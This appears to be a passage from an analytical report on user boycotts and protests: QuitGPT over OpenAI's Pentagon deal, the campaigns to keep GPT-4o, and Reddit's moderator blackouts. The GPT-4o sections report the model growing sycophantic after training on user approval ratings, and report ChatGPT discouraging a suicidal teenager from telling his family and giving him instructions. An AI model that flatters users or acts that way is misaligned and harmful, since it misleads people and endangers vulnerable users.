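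The pattern was different in the United States, where the dispute got the most attention. Between January and April, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market there fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1% and Gemini's stayed near 25%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Claude therefore gained more share than ChatGPT lost. Claude also had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to March 5, and Huang says many people who removed ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude.

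Claude was already growing before the dispute, though. Anthropic had run Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. They raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER, and moved it from 42nd place in Apple's App Store into the top ten. The Pentagon news then helped take it to first. Similarweb, another research firm, estimated that Claude's US downloads that week were about 20 times their January level but cautioned that other factors may have contributed. People who switched on principle also moved to a product with military uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the US military had used Anthropic's models to help identify targets in Iran, despite Hegseth's ban.

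### How easily people change chatbots

The historian Rutger Bregman argued that quitting ChatGPT takes ten seconds and that users give up essentially nothing, because the alternatives are as good or better. His appeal, reproduced in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, partly answers the free-rider problem.

Surveys suggest that many customers are only loosely attached. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, or $5 a month on a $20 plan. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 15% said they would stop using AI tools, so roughly a third would leave. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and saying you would cancel is easier than cancelling. QuitGPT's 200,000 cancellations come to about 0.2% of the 100 million paying subscribers OpenAI had later in the year. If both figures are roughly right,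 a $5 price rise would drive away far more subscribers than the Pentagon contract did.

Most of ChatGPT's paying users can at least decide for themselves whether to cancel. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 79% of them paid for their own plans, while 72% of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot came from an employer or school. A similar boycott of Copilot would have to persuade those employers and schools.

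Keeping people away is harder. Apptopia found that half of casual users stop using AI apps in a given month, and that about a quarter of those who have stopped return the next month. If a quarter returned every month, only 42% of those who quit would still be away after three months. Casual users are also the least valuable to the company. The heaviest users almost never stop altogether, and a boycott that fails to reach them will look to the company much like ordinary turnover.

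### Why OpenAI reopened the contract

OpenAI announced the amendment three days after the deal, before most of the departures that people later credited to the boycott. By then it had seen one weekend of cancellations and angry reviews. Uninstalls peaked a week after the amendment, so the worst losses could not have prompted it, and it did not prevent them. Fear of larger losses may still have played a part, since OpenAI's main rival was climbing to first place in the App Store.

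The amendment's content suggests that critics other than QuitGPT influenced it. QuitGPT wanted OpenAI to refuse mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and to end its executives' donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit). OpenAI did not change the weapons clause or promise anything about donations. It did address a specific weakness in the surveillance clause, which had not covered purchased data. Altman said there had been "so much focus" on surveillance that the company wanted to make the point especially clear. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees in its own talks, so OpenAI also had a rival's example of what a stronger clause should cover.

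OpenAI's employees were also pressing for changes. Many signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report to staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it", in a post with nearly 500,000 views. Altman first apologized in an internal message, which he then shared publicly. Employees have leverage that subscribers lack, because a few dozen senior researchers would be hard to replace and Anthropic would happily hire them. QuitGPT's organizers credited both public and employee pressure.

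The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just broken with Anthropic and needed another supplier, and Axios reported that OpenAI's deal appeared to be at risk unless someone addressed the surveillance concerns. Altman approached Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, to rework the contract. The department had insisted that it did not intend to spy on Americans, so it could accept the new wording without admitting a change of plan. One official told Axios that the amendment proved the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

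We can't determine what the boycott added by comparing OpenAI with Google and xAI, which also made deals for classified work without facing a boycott on this scale. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received on either company, but the government had not yet released their classified agreements. OpenAI's oversight section is also dated February 27, before the protests could have had any effect.

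The backlash as a whole very likely produced the amendment. Altman said as much in his apology, and he reworked the exact clause that critics had attacked. That puts QuitGPT among the roughly one in four prominent boycotts that end in some concession, but how much its members contributed is unknown. Employees and lawyers could explain what was wrong with the clause, and the cancellations gave OpenAI another reason to listen to them.

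The concession was also narrow. It restricted what one customer may do with OpenAI's models but did not require the company to retrain them or rewrite its model specification. OpenAI says it can enforce its limits with classifiers (programs that check how people use a model) and with its own security-cleared staff working alongside the military. Yet Altman told employees on March 3 that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cited. Campaigners also cannot check the result on a classified network, whereas the users who campaigned in 2025 for the return of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, could check whether OpenAI had restored it.

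### From QuitGPT to a boycott of all generative AI

QuitGPT continued after March and began to target institutions as well as individual subscribers. It gained organizers at universities including Harvard, Stanford and Edinburgh. At Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures on a petition for the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year, as much as thousands of individual subscriptions.

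Later in the year, QuitGPT's organizers turned to politicians. Their new campaign, described in QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, asks candidates to refuse money from Leading the Future, a super PAC whose founders include Brockman. More than 50 organizations joined. The change of target makes sense because cancelled subscriptions had not ended the donations that started the boycott.

On September 9 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, called for a much broader boycott. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the leading developers were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. He relied mainly on statements by their own staff. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had just written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company did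 not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been similarly frank a few days earlier.

Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he worries about engineered diseases, wars that begin with AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. He thinks these dangers come from machines that are too unreliable for the power people give them, rather than too intelligent. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust to follow instructions consistently. He would end the boycott once developers have better technical and political answers. He called it "a last but possibly necessary resort" and would prefer government action.

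Marcus's boycott would be much harder to join than QuitGPT. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude loses very little, but Marcus asks people to give up all such tools, including ones they may need for work. His boycott would also be harder to win. OpenAI could change a contract clause over a weekend, but Marcus thinks the fault may lie in language models themselves, because their outputs are probabilistic and sometimes bafflingly wrong. A developer might have to start again with a different technology. Marcus also doesn't say how reliable the tools must become before boycotters should return, which gives companies less reason to try to satisfy them.

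Marcus expected the objection that Chinese developers would carry on even if American customers weakened American companies, so the dangerous systems might still arrive from China. The political commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin had made a similar point about regulation that same day, writing that efforts to slow AI down had to be global. Marcus replied that the United States should make a deal with China.

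An agreement that both countries could verify would meet the objection, but a boycott is an indirect way to get one, because it takes money from OpenAI and only governments can sign a treaty. Marcus wrote in the same essay that he had lost faith in his own government. His best case is that a costly boycott would lead the companies to lobby for an agreement, since limits would hurt them less if their competitors were also bound. That would take far larger losses than QuitGPT caused.

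Six weeks earlier, on July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a similar request. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. They were far fewer than QuitGPT's 4.5 million supporters, but each could withhold far more than a subscriber could, and companies could not easily tell the public that their own researchers misunderstood the technology. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and published detailed proposals in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The similarity between the titles suggests the letter had some influence, though Amodei had his own reasons for concern about the pace of AI.

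The letter put less direct pressure on employers than the staff protest at OpenAI had in March. The OpenAI employees objected to a clause that their own chief executive could renegotiate, and they got a partial answer within three days. The July signers addressed the government, so an employer could fully agree with them and still change nothing until Congress or the president acted.

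## The users who got GPT-4o restored and later lost it

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, its AI companion app. Many users reacted as if their companion had died and accused the company of betraying them, as Lai recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). After weeks of protest, Luka restored the feature in March, but only for people who had joined before February 1.

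Luka had a strong commercial reason to satisfy these users, because people attached to their companions were its market. It could also calm them without offering erotic role-play to everyone who signed up later. OpenAI made a similar compromise in August 2025. It removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, and restored it a few days later for paying customers only. But the people most attached to GPT-4o were a very small part of OpenAI's business, and they lost the model permanently six months later.

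### How users taught the model to flatter them

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and its users helped make it likeable. OpenAI's researchers showed them millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima. This preference data came from ordinary customers, most of whom had no thought of influencing the company.

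In April 2025 OpenAI also began training ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes the model more flattering, although nobody asked for flattery.

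OpenAI thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the model's memory and newer training data, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) under control. The updated model praised people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that people in a small trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had some warning, because the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off, but the company followed the trial results and finished releasing the update on April 25.

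Users on X and Reddit immediately mocked it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to a version from late March. Altman thought that version was also too flattering, but OpenAI wanted to keep its improvements in science and coding.

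Users had therefore pushed the model in opposite directions within a few days. Those who clicked the thumbs-up button changed its behavior without organizing or making a demand. Other users then complained in public and got a partial reversal in three days. They had an advantage over most protesters because they were only asking OpenAI to follow its own model specification, which already discouraged sycophancy.

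OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back models with serious behavioral problems, even if users liked them in trials. This was a real safety concession, but the complaints were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI was already working on such tests and its own tone team had been right.

### Restored within days, retired after six months

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that users had no transition period. A Reddit post calling the launch a "bait-and-switch" got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The Reddit poster said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

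Altman conceded the next day, writing on Reddit that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 the model was in the model menu for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. People on the free plan did not get it back.

The protest also affected GPT-5. Later in August, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal, adding phrases such as "Good question". The company said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a person's question differs from flattery. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and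 OpenAI (2026) said feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped both versions.

But subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In September OpenAI introduced a router that could send sensitive parts of a conversation to another model, whatever the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on September 27 that this could happen mid-chat, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users could see that GPT-4o had returned to the model menu, but they had a harder time telling which model had written a particular reply. OpenAI said ChatGPT would identify the active model if a user asked.

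In October OpenAI also changed its written rules. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a new section of the model specification that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI gave this section its highest level of authority. The change came two months after the protesters got GPT-4o back, and it discouraged part of what many of them valued in the model.

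Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream with Altman at the end of that month. He said the model had harmed some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage understated GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because it counted free users, who could not select it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users had paid plans, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Subscribers also had to find GPT-4o in a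 submenu for every new chat.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which called for retiring Altman instead of GPT-4o. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived while Altman was recording a podcast. OpenAI kept to its planned retirement date, though business and university customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some people tried to build a replacement through the API, the service that lets software developers use OpenAI's models. They could still use a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but on February 17 OpenAI removed the API model that followed ChatGPT's later updates.

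### What the protesters asked for

Two researchers have studied posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025, and two people classified them by hand. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who called the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a creative partner in a business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

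Lai also wanted to know why private grievances had turned into a protest about rights. Lai searched the posts for set phrases that mentioned a loss of choice or demanded rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made such demands, compared with 14.9% of the others (a ratio of 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68). Lai found no clear link between mentioning a loss of choice and using the language of friendship or grief.

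The language of rights was much more common in posts with the strongest wording about lost choice. It appeared in 51.6% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 14.6% of the 41 posts that said plainly that OpenAI had taken a choice away and 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice.

That last group had only 31 posts, so the jump rests on 16 posts. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, about four each, so a few prolific people could have written many of the 16. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because someone who complains that a company forced a change on them is already close to making a claim about consent. Lai calls the result an association and treats the jump as suggestive. The result fits the complaints of paying customers, many of whom were angry that OpenAI had made the decision for them.

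Wu's study is much larger and also covers the second protest. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini apply them to the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to code. Each post got at most one main theme. About 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and 48% made a specific claim.

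| Main theme (% of coded posts) | Reason (% of posts giving one) | Claim (% of posts making one) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and trust in the company: 15.3 | Trust and a continuing relationship: 36.7 | Hold OpenAI accountable: 46.3 |
| Experiences with GPT-4o: 14.9 | Style and quality of its answers: 30.6 | Restore or keep access: 42.1 |
| Campaigning: 10.9 | Users' rights and fair treatment: 29.2 | Stop interfering with the model's behavior: 20.8 |
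| User rights and AI governance: 9.7 | No equal substitute: 28.2 | Give users more control: 19.8 |
| GPT-4o's distinctive value: 9.5 | Public value and ethics: 25.2 | Stop stigmatizing users: 12.9 |
| Routing, safeguards and other changes to the model: 7.9 | Personal support and shared history: 11.4 | Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI: 12.2 |
| Management of the transition: 6.7 | Other: 1.6 | Make transitions fair: 11.6 |
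| Alternatives to GPT-4o: 2.3 | | Preserve the model or allow independent use: 3.5 |
| No clear main theme: 22.8 | | Other: 1.4 |
| | | Compensate users: 1.1 |

Accountability, the most common claim, meant that OpenAI should disclose and explain major changes, answer users' concerns and take responsibility for the effects. Many protesters therefore wanted transparency as well as the old model. Of the posts that made a claim, 58% did not explicitly ask for access. That figure probably understates the demand for access, because Wu's rules did not count the hashtag #keep4o as a request, although it arguably is one.

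The sample cannot show what GPT-4o's users as a whole wanted. People who were glad to see the model go had little reason to use the hashtag, and those who quietly switched to GPT-5 are missing too. Accounts averaged nearly ten posts each, so the percentages give more weight to the most active campaigners.

The coding adds more uncertainty. Wu checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between one human coder and the majority verdict of five language models was fair to good, with kappa scores between 0.52 and 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Wu has not yet checked the coding of themes or claims, and accountability leads access by only four percentage points, so better coding could reverse their order.

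Protesters in both studies seldom talked about leaving. Only 2.3% of Wu's coded posts were mainly about alternatives, and Lai saw few accounts of moving to another service. People who joined QuitGPT could easily replace ChatGPT, but someone who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o couldn't move him to another service. This made the protesters persistent, but it also weakened their bargaining position, because a company has less reason to make concessions to customers who seem unlikely to leave.

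### Warmth against safety

OpenAI had worried about attachment to chatbots for years. Replika used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and some OpenAI employees thought it was too risky to let emotionally vulnerable people depend on the chatbot. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager, took his own life in April 2025 after ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family about his plans and gave him instructions. By February 2026 OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o.

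These cases are serious, but they do not show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. People who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or distressed may use it more.

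Many GPT-4o users thought OpenAI was taking away something that helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of suicide and encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said it had made her more confident, and she warned that its removal might lead to suicides. Others compared the alarm over GPT-4o to the old panic about violent video games. They thought adults should be able to choose a product that helps them even if it harms a small number of other people.

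Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend. Removing the model therefore risked harming some of the same vulnerable people OpenAI wanted to protect. Lai adds that a company that encourages people to treat a model as a companion takes on obligations when it ends the relationship. That is a good argument for long notice and a careful transition, but a weaker one for keeping the model indefinitely.

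Some users also said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* with 14 scripted conversations about subjects like grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each conversation five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies, and had a language model score every reply from 1 to 10.

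Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences among the three models were not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had self-harmed, GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6 while the teenager was first describing the problem, and GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice best left to professionals, and it scored 9.28 for the safety of its advice, against 9.70 for GPT-4o.

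Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misdiagnosed the change, but their experiment doesn't quite support this. They used a system prompt to instruct every model to be warm, which may have hidden the difference in default tone that users complained about. They tested GPT-5-mini through the API, while the 2026 protesters objected to GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. A ten-message script can't reproduce months of shared conversation. No human expert checked the scores, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool.

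The study doesn't entirely support OpenAI either. GPT-4o scored 9.91 for keeping appropriate boundaries between a person and an AI, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 9.89. On this test, the older model was worse at noticing danger but no worse at discouraging an unhealthy relationship. Short conversations may not reveal unhealthy relationships, because dependence usually takes longer to develop.

OpenAI's commercial interests sometimes favored a less cautious ChatGPT. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users and that the company faced its fiercest competition yet. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and would let ChatGPT be friendlier. The Keep4o movement may have contributed to this, but losing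 ground to competitors would have given OpenAI reason to make ChatGPT warmer anyway.

### Why the first protest won and the second failed

The second protest was louder than the first. Posts under the hashtag peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, so lack of effort does not explain the defeat.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning. It had been the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI did not know how many customers it might lose. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* links GPT-4o's return to cancellations, though their number is unclear. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

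In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that the system that chose a model for each question had also broken for much of the first day of the launch, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the anger was probably about that fault rather than GPT-4o's personality. Restoring the old model was a quick way to calm users, and it was fairly easy because OpenAI was still running it for developers.

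Altman's first concession had included a promise to watch usage, and by January OpenAI had six months of figures that gave it a reason to end the concession. If 100,000 people on $20 plans had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $24 million, or about 0.05% of its revenue at the November 2026 pace. With 500,000 cancellations, the loss would have been about 0.24%.

The other concessions had probably divided the protesters. Users who mainly wanted a friendlier tone could now adjust GPT-5.2's warmth, and users who needed time to move a writing project had gotten six months. The remaining protesters were more likely to want GPT-4o itself, which no new setting could provide.

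Keeping the model had also become riskier. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because the company had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. Lawyers for the plaintiffs credited their lawsuits with the retirement. They have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because each additional month of offering GPT-4o could have brought new claims from people OpenAI already knew were vulnerable. The protesters were asking OpenAI to accept that risk for a group that brought in very little money.

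Some of what these users won outlasted GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, but it kept adjusting the tone of that model's successors and said GPT-5.3 directly reflected user feedback. In May it also gave longer notice of retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say in its release notes whether the protests were the reason.

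## The Reddit moderator blackouts of 2015 and 2023

GPT-4o's users could cancel or complain, but they couldn't stop anyone else from using ChatGPT. Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit had more power to disrupt. They run its subreddits, communities that each cover one subject, and until 2024 they could close a subreddit to the public at will. In July 2015 and June 2023, moderators staged blackouts, closing thousands of subreddits at once in protest.

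Reddit's users have written a lot of the text that AI developers use for pretraining, and the 2023 blackout began after Reddit decided to charge for access to that text. Reddit's moderators therefore seemed well placed to put pressure on AI developers as well as on Reddit.

### Unpaid work and the power to close a community

Moderators write a subreddit's rules, remove spam and abuse, ban people and recruit other moderators. Many also run live interviews or build bots, programs that handle routine tasks. Some sites pay for this kind of work. In Social Media Collective's *What Just Happened on Reddit?* (2015), J. Nathan Matias, a doctoral student then studying Reddit's moderators, wrote that the Huffington Post was checking 450,000 comments a day at between half a cent and 25 cents each. That comes to between about $0.8 million and $41 million a year.

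Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, estimated how much moderation work Reddit gets for free. They obtained private activity logs from 126 subreddits, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 human moderators. The logs recorded when each action ended but not when it began, so the researchers estimated its duration as the time since the same moderator's previous action. If that was more than 60 seconds, they assumed the moderator had taken a break and used that person's median time for the same kind of action instead.

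If a moderator removes comments at 9:00:00, 9:00:20 and 9:00:50, the second removal counts as 20 seconds and the third as 30. The first has no earlier action to measure from, so it gets the median, which is 25 seconds if these are the only removals on record. The total is 75 seconds.

Li and her colleagues then used public signs of activity to extend the estimate to the rest of Reddit. They concluded that moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, the equivalent of about 82 full-time jobs. At $20 an hour, the median rate that American freelance moderators advertised, the work was worth $3.4 million a year, or about 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The true amount is higher, because the logs leave out discussions among moderators and their replies to users' messages. The busiest 10% of moderators in the sample accounted for 68% of the time, while the median moderator spent 10 seconds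 a day.

The $3.4 million is a poor measure of the moderators' leverage. Reddit could have paid that much, but it would have struggled to hire people who knew each subject and whom the members would accept. The moderators also had a more immediate threat, which was to make their subreddits private so that only people they had approved could read or post there. Reddit could then no longer show ads there to everyone else, and the posts disappeared from the public web and could eventually drop out of search results. Losing search visibility mattered because many people add "reddit" to their Google searches to get better answers, as Context's *What the Reddit blackouts mean for unpaid content moderators* points out.

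### The blackout of July 2015

The 2015 blackout began after Reddit dismissed Victoria Taylor, an employee who helped moderators run live interviews with well-known people. The moderators of r/IAmA, the subreddit that hosted the interviews, found out in the middle of one and closed the subreddit while they decided what to do. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) reports that moderators of other large subreddits saw the dismissal as another sign that the company ignored them. Within days, more than 2,200 subreddits had closed.

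The protesters wanted better moderation software and better communication with the company. They did not ask for pay, unlike the volunteers who ran AOL chat rooms in the 1990s, who sued over unpaid wages and eventually won $15 million. Many Reddit moderators valued their independence and did not see themselves as working for the company. Some hoped the blackout would give more influence to Reddit employees who were already arguing for moderators' interests, much as QuitGPT's cancellations may have helped OpenAI's staff.

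Reddit agreed to the demands within hours. Its chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week later, and within two months the company had hired its first chief technology officer, partly to improve the moderators' software. Because Reddit responded so quickly and its promises closely matched the demands, the blackout very likely caused them. Pao's resignation is harder to attribute, because users with quite different aims had started a petition for her dismissal weeks earlier. They wanted Reddit to restore the fat-shaming groups it had banned.

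The blackout may have cost Reddit very little. It interrupted advertising on part of the site for about half a day, and Matias thought the controversy might have attracted enough visitors to make up for it. Subreddits that stayed open gained unusually many subscribers. Another blackout was a bigger threat to Reddit, and some moderators added timers to their pages, threatening to close again if the company did not make satisfactory changes.

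The improvement does not seem to have lasted. In 2023 many moderators still relied on third-party software, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes how training and support for moderators on Reddit and similar platforms declined over the years. Wu et al. (2025), who studied a dispute at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, note that the concessions online communities win have often been temporary.

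### Which communities joined

In *Going Dark* (2016), Matias investigated why some moderators joined the 2015 blackout and most did not. Of the 52,735 active subreddits he studied, 2,278 (about 4%) took part. These included some of the largest subreddits, so millions of readers lost access to major parts of the site.

He first read public statements and discussions from hundreds of subreddits and interviewed moderators on both sides. He then posted possible explanations on Reddit and revised his statistical models with the moderators' help until they agreed that the analysis was fair. Social Media Collective's *How do users take collective action against online platforms* (2016) summarizes the results:

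- Subreddits whose moderators had more work, or riskier work, were more likely to join.
- Subreddits with more moderators were also more likely to join.
- Moderators who took part in "metareddits", subreddits about Reddit itself, were more likely to join, and isolated subreddits were less likely to.
- Subreddits whose moderators participated more in their own communities were less likely to join.
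- The "default" subreddits helped to organize the protest and negotiate with Reddit, but were no more or less likely to join once Matias accounted for the other factors.

These are associations, so they can't prove that a heavier workload, for example, made anyone protest, but they help explain how the moderators overcame the free-rider problem. A few moderators could shut out millions of people. They could also see which subreddits had closed, and many already knew one another.

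The finding about moderators who took part in their own communities may reflect a conflict of interest. Moderators decided whether to protest, but subscribers lost the use of the subreddit when it closed. Some moderators held votes, though many people suspected that outsiders had influenced the results. Others closed their subreddits without asking anyone, and a few lost their positions for it. The moderators of one recipe subreddit joined briefly, then reopened it and apologized in time for people planning Fourth of July parties. Some subreddits for people in urgent need of support stayed open because their moderators thought closing could do harm.

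### Apps, AI companies and the blackout of 2023

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, which lets outside programs read and post on the site. Software developers had used the API to build alternative apps, and AI developers had used Reddit's text to train models, both without paying. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter et al., 2025) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave the training of language models as the main reason for the change. He also complained about the expense of supporting other companies' apps.

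From July 1, programs registered with Reddit could make 100 requests a minute for free. Beyond that, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 requests. The developer of Apollo, an app with about 900,000 daily users, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year. That is about $22 per daily user, while Reddit earned about $12 a year in advertising from each of its own daily users. The price was therefore well above what Reddit needed to replace the advertising revenue it lost to Apollo. Reddit may have set it with AI developers in mind, since they could afford far more than a small app maker.

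Moderators objected partly because many of them used the outside apps and other tools to remove spam and hateful posts quickly. They also objected because blind users relied on some of the apps, as Reddit's own app did not work well with screen readers. The organizers asked Reddit to lower the charges enough for the popular apps to keep operating.

Nearly 9,000 subreddits closed in the week of June 12, 2023, about four times as many as in 2015, according to *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The closures briefly crashed the site. More than 4,000 subreddits were still closed that Friday, including r/music and r/videos, which each have tens of millions of subscribers.

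Schmitz and Samory's *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (2025) compares participation in the two blackouts. It draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who explained social conflicts through the positions people occupy and the resources they control. The paper argues that both protests came from growing tension over who controls Reddit, as a loosely organized site became a company with standardized rules. This helps explain why the 2023 protest was larger even though the immediate complaint, about API pricing, was quite technical. Some communities again stayed out. GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout* looked at 115,093 posts from r/Depression, a support community that remained open and did not mention the protest.

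Activity fell during the 2023 blackout, but some of it moved to subreddits that stayed open. Waltenberger and colleagues found that comments by users of third-party apps dropped sharply in the first days. At the same time, an unusually large number of people posted for the first time in the popular subreddits among those still open. Reddit could sell ads on those pages, so it lost less revenue than the number of closed subreddits would suggest.

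Even a complete shutdown would not have cost Reddit much at first. Its revenue in 2023 was $804 million, or about $2.2 million a day. Many subreddits had planned to close for only 48 hours, and earning nothing in that time would have cost the company $4.4 million, about 0.5% of the year's revenue. Like the advertisers who left Facebook for a month, these moderators had announced in advance when their protest would end, so the company knew how long it needed to wait.

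Reddit kept the API free for moderators' tools and bots, and for some noncommercial apps that served disabled users. These exemptions addressed some of the protesters' concerns, but it is unclear how much the protest contributed to them. Reddit depended on moderators' labor, so it had its own reason to keep their tools working.

Reddit refused to lower the price for the popular apps. Huffman said that Reddit would not let the closed subreddits stay offline indefinitely, even if it had to find new moderators. The threat was credible because Reddit could remove any moderator, and it replaced those at large subreddits who refused to reopen. Moderators who had spent years building a community had to reopen it or lose control of it. Apollo and the other main apps shut down on July 1.

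### How many people left

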